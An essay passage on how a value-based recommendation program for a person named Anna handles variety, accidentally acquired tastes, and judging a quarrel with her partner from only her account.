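Variety is the least obvious case. Suppose a walk is worth 84 to Anna and a museum 70, but each is worth 20 less if she did the same thing the Saturday before. A program given only the 84 and the 70 sends her walking every week, and after the first Saturday each walk is worth 64. If she alternates, she averages 77. Both of the program's numbers are right, but they leave out part of what she values. A program that was also given the 20 would have her alternate without a separate instruction. But if her switching is only noise, the loss of variety is the improvement Kahneman had in mind.

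Even so, people acquire some tastes by accident. Anna may come to love opera after a friend persuades her to go, even though a program with perfect knowledge of her earlier values would not have booked it. She could ask the program to pick something unlikely at random now and then, and accept that most of these evenings will be worse than a walk.

Her partner's case is different because the program lacks information about the world. A program could weigh honesty and patience exactly as Anna does and still misjudge a quarrel, since it has only her account. Better information about her values might even make a mistaken verdict more persuasive, because it would appeal to what she cares about most. The program needs to get her partner's account or tell her that it's missing.
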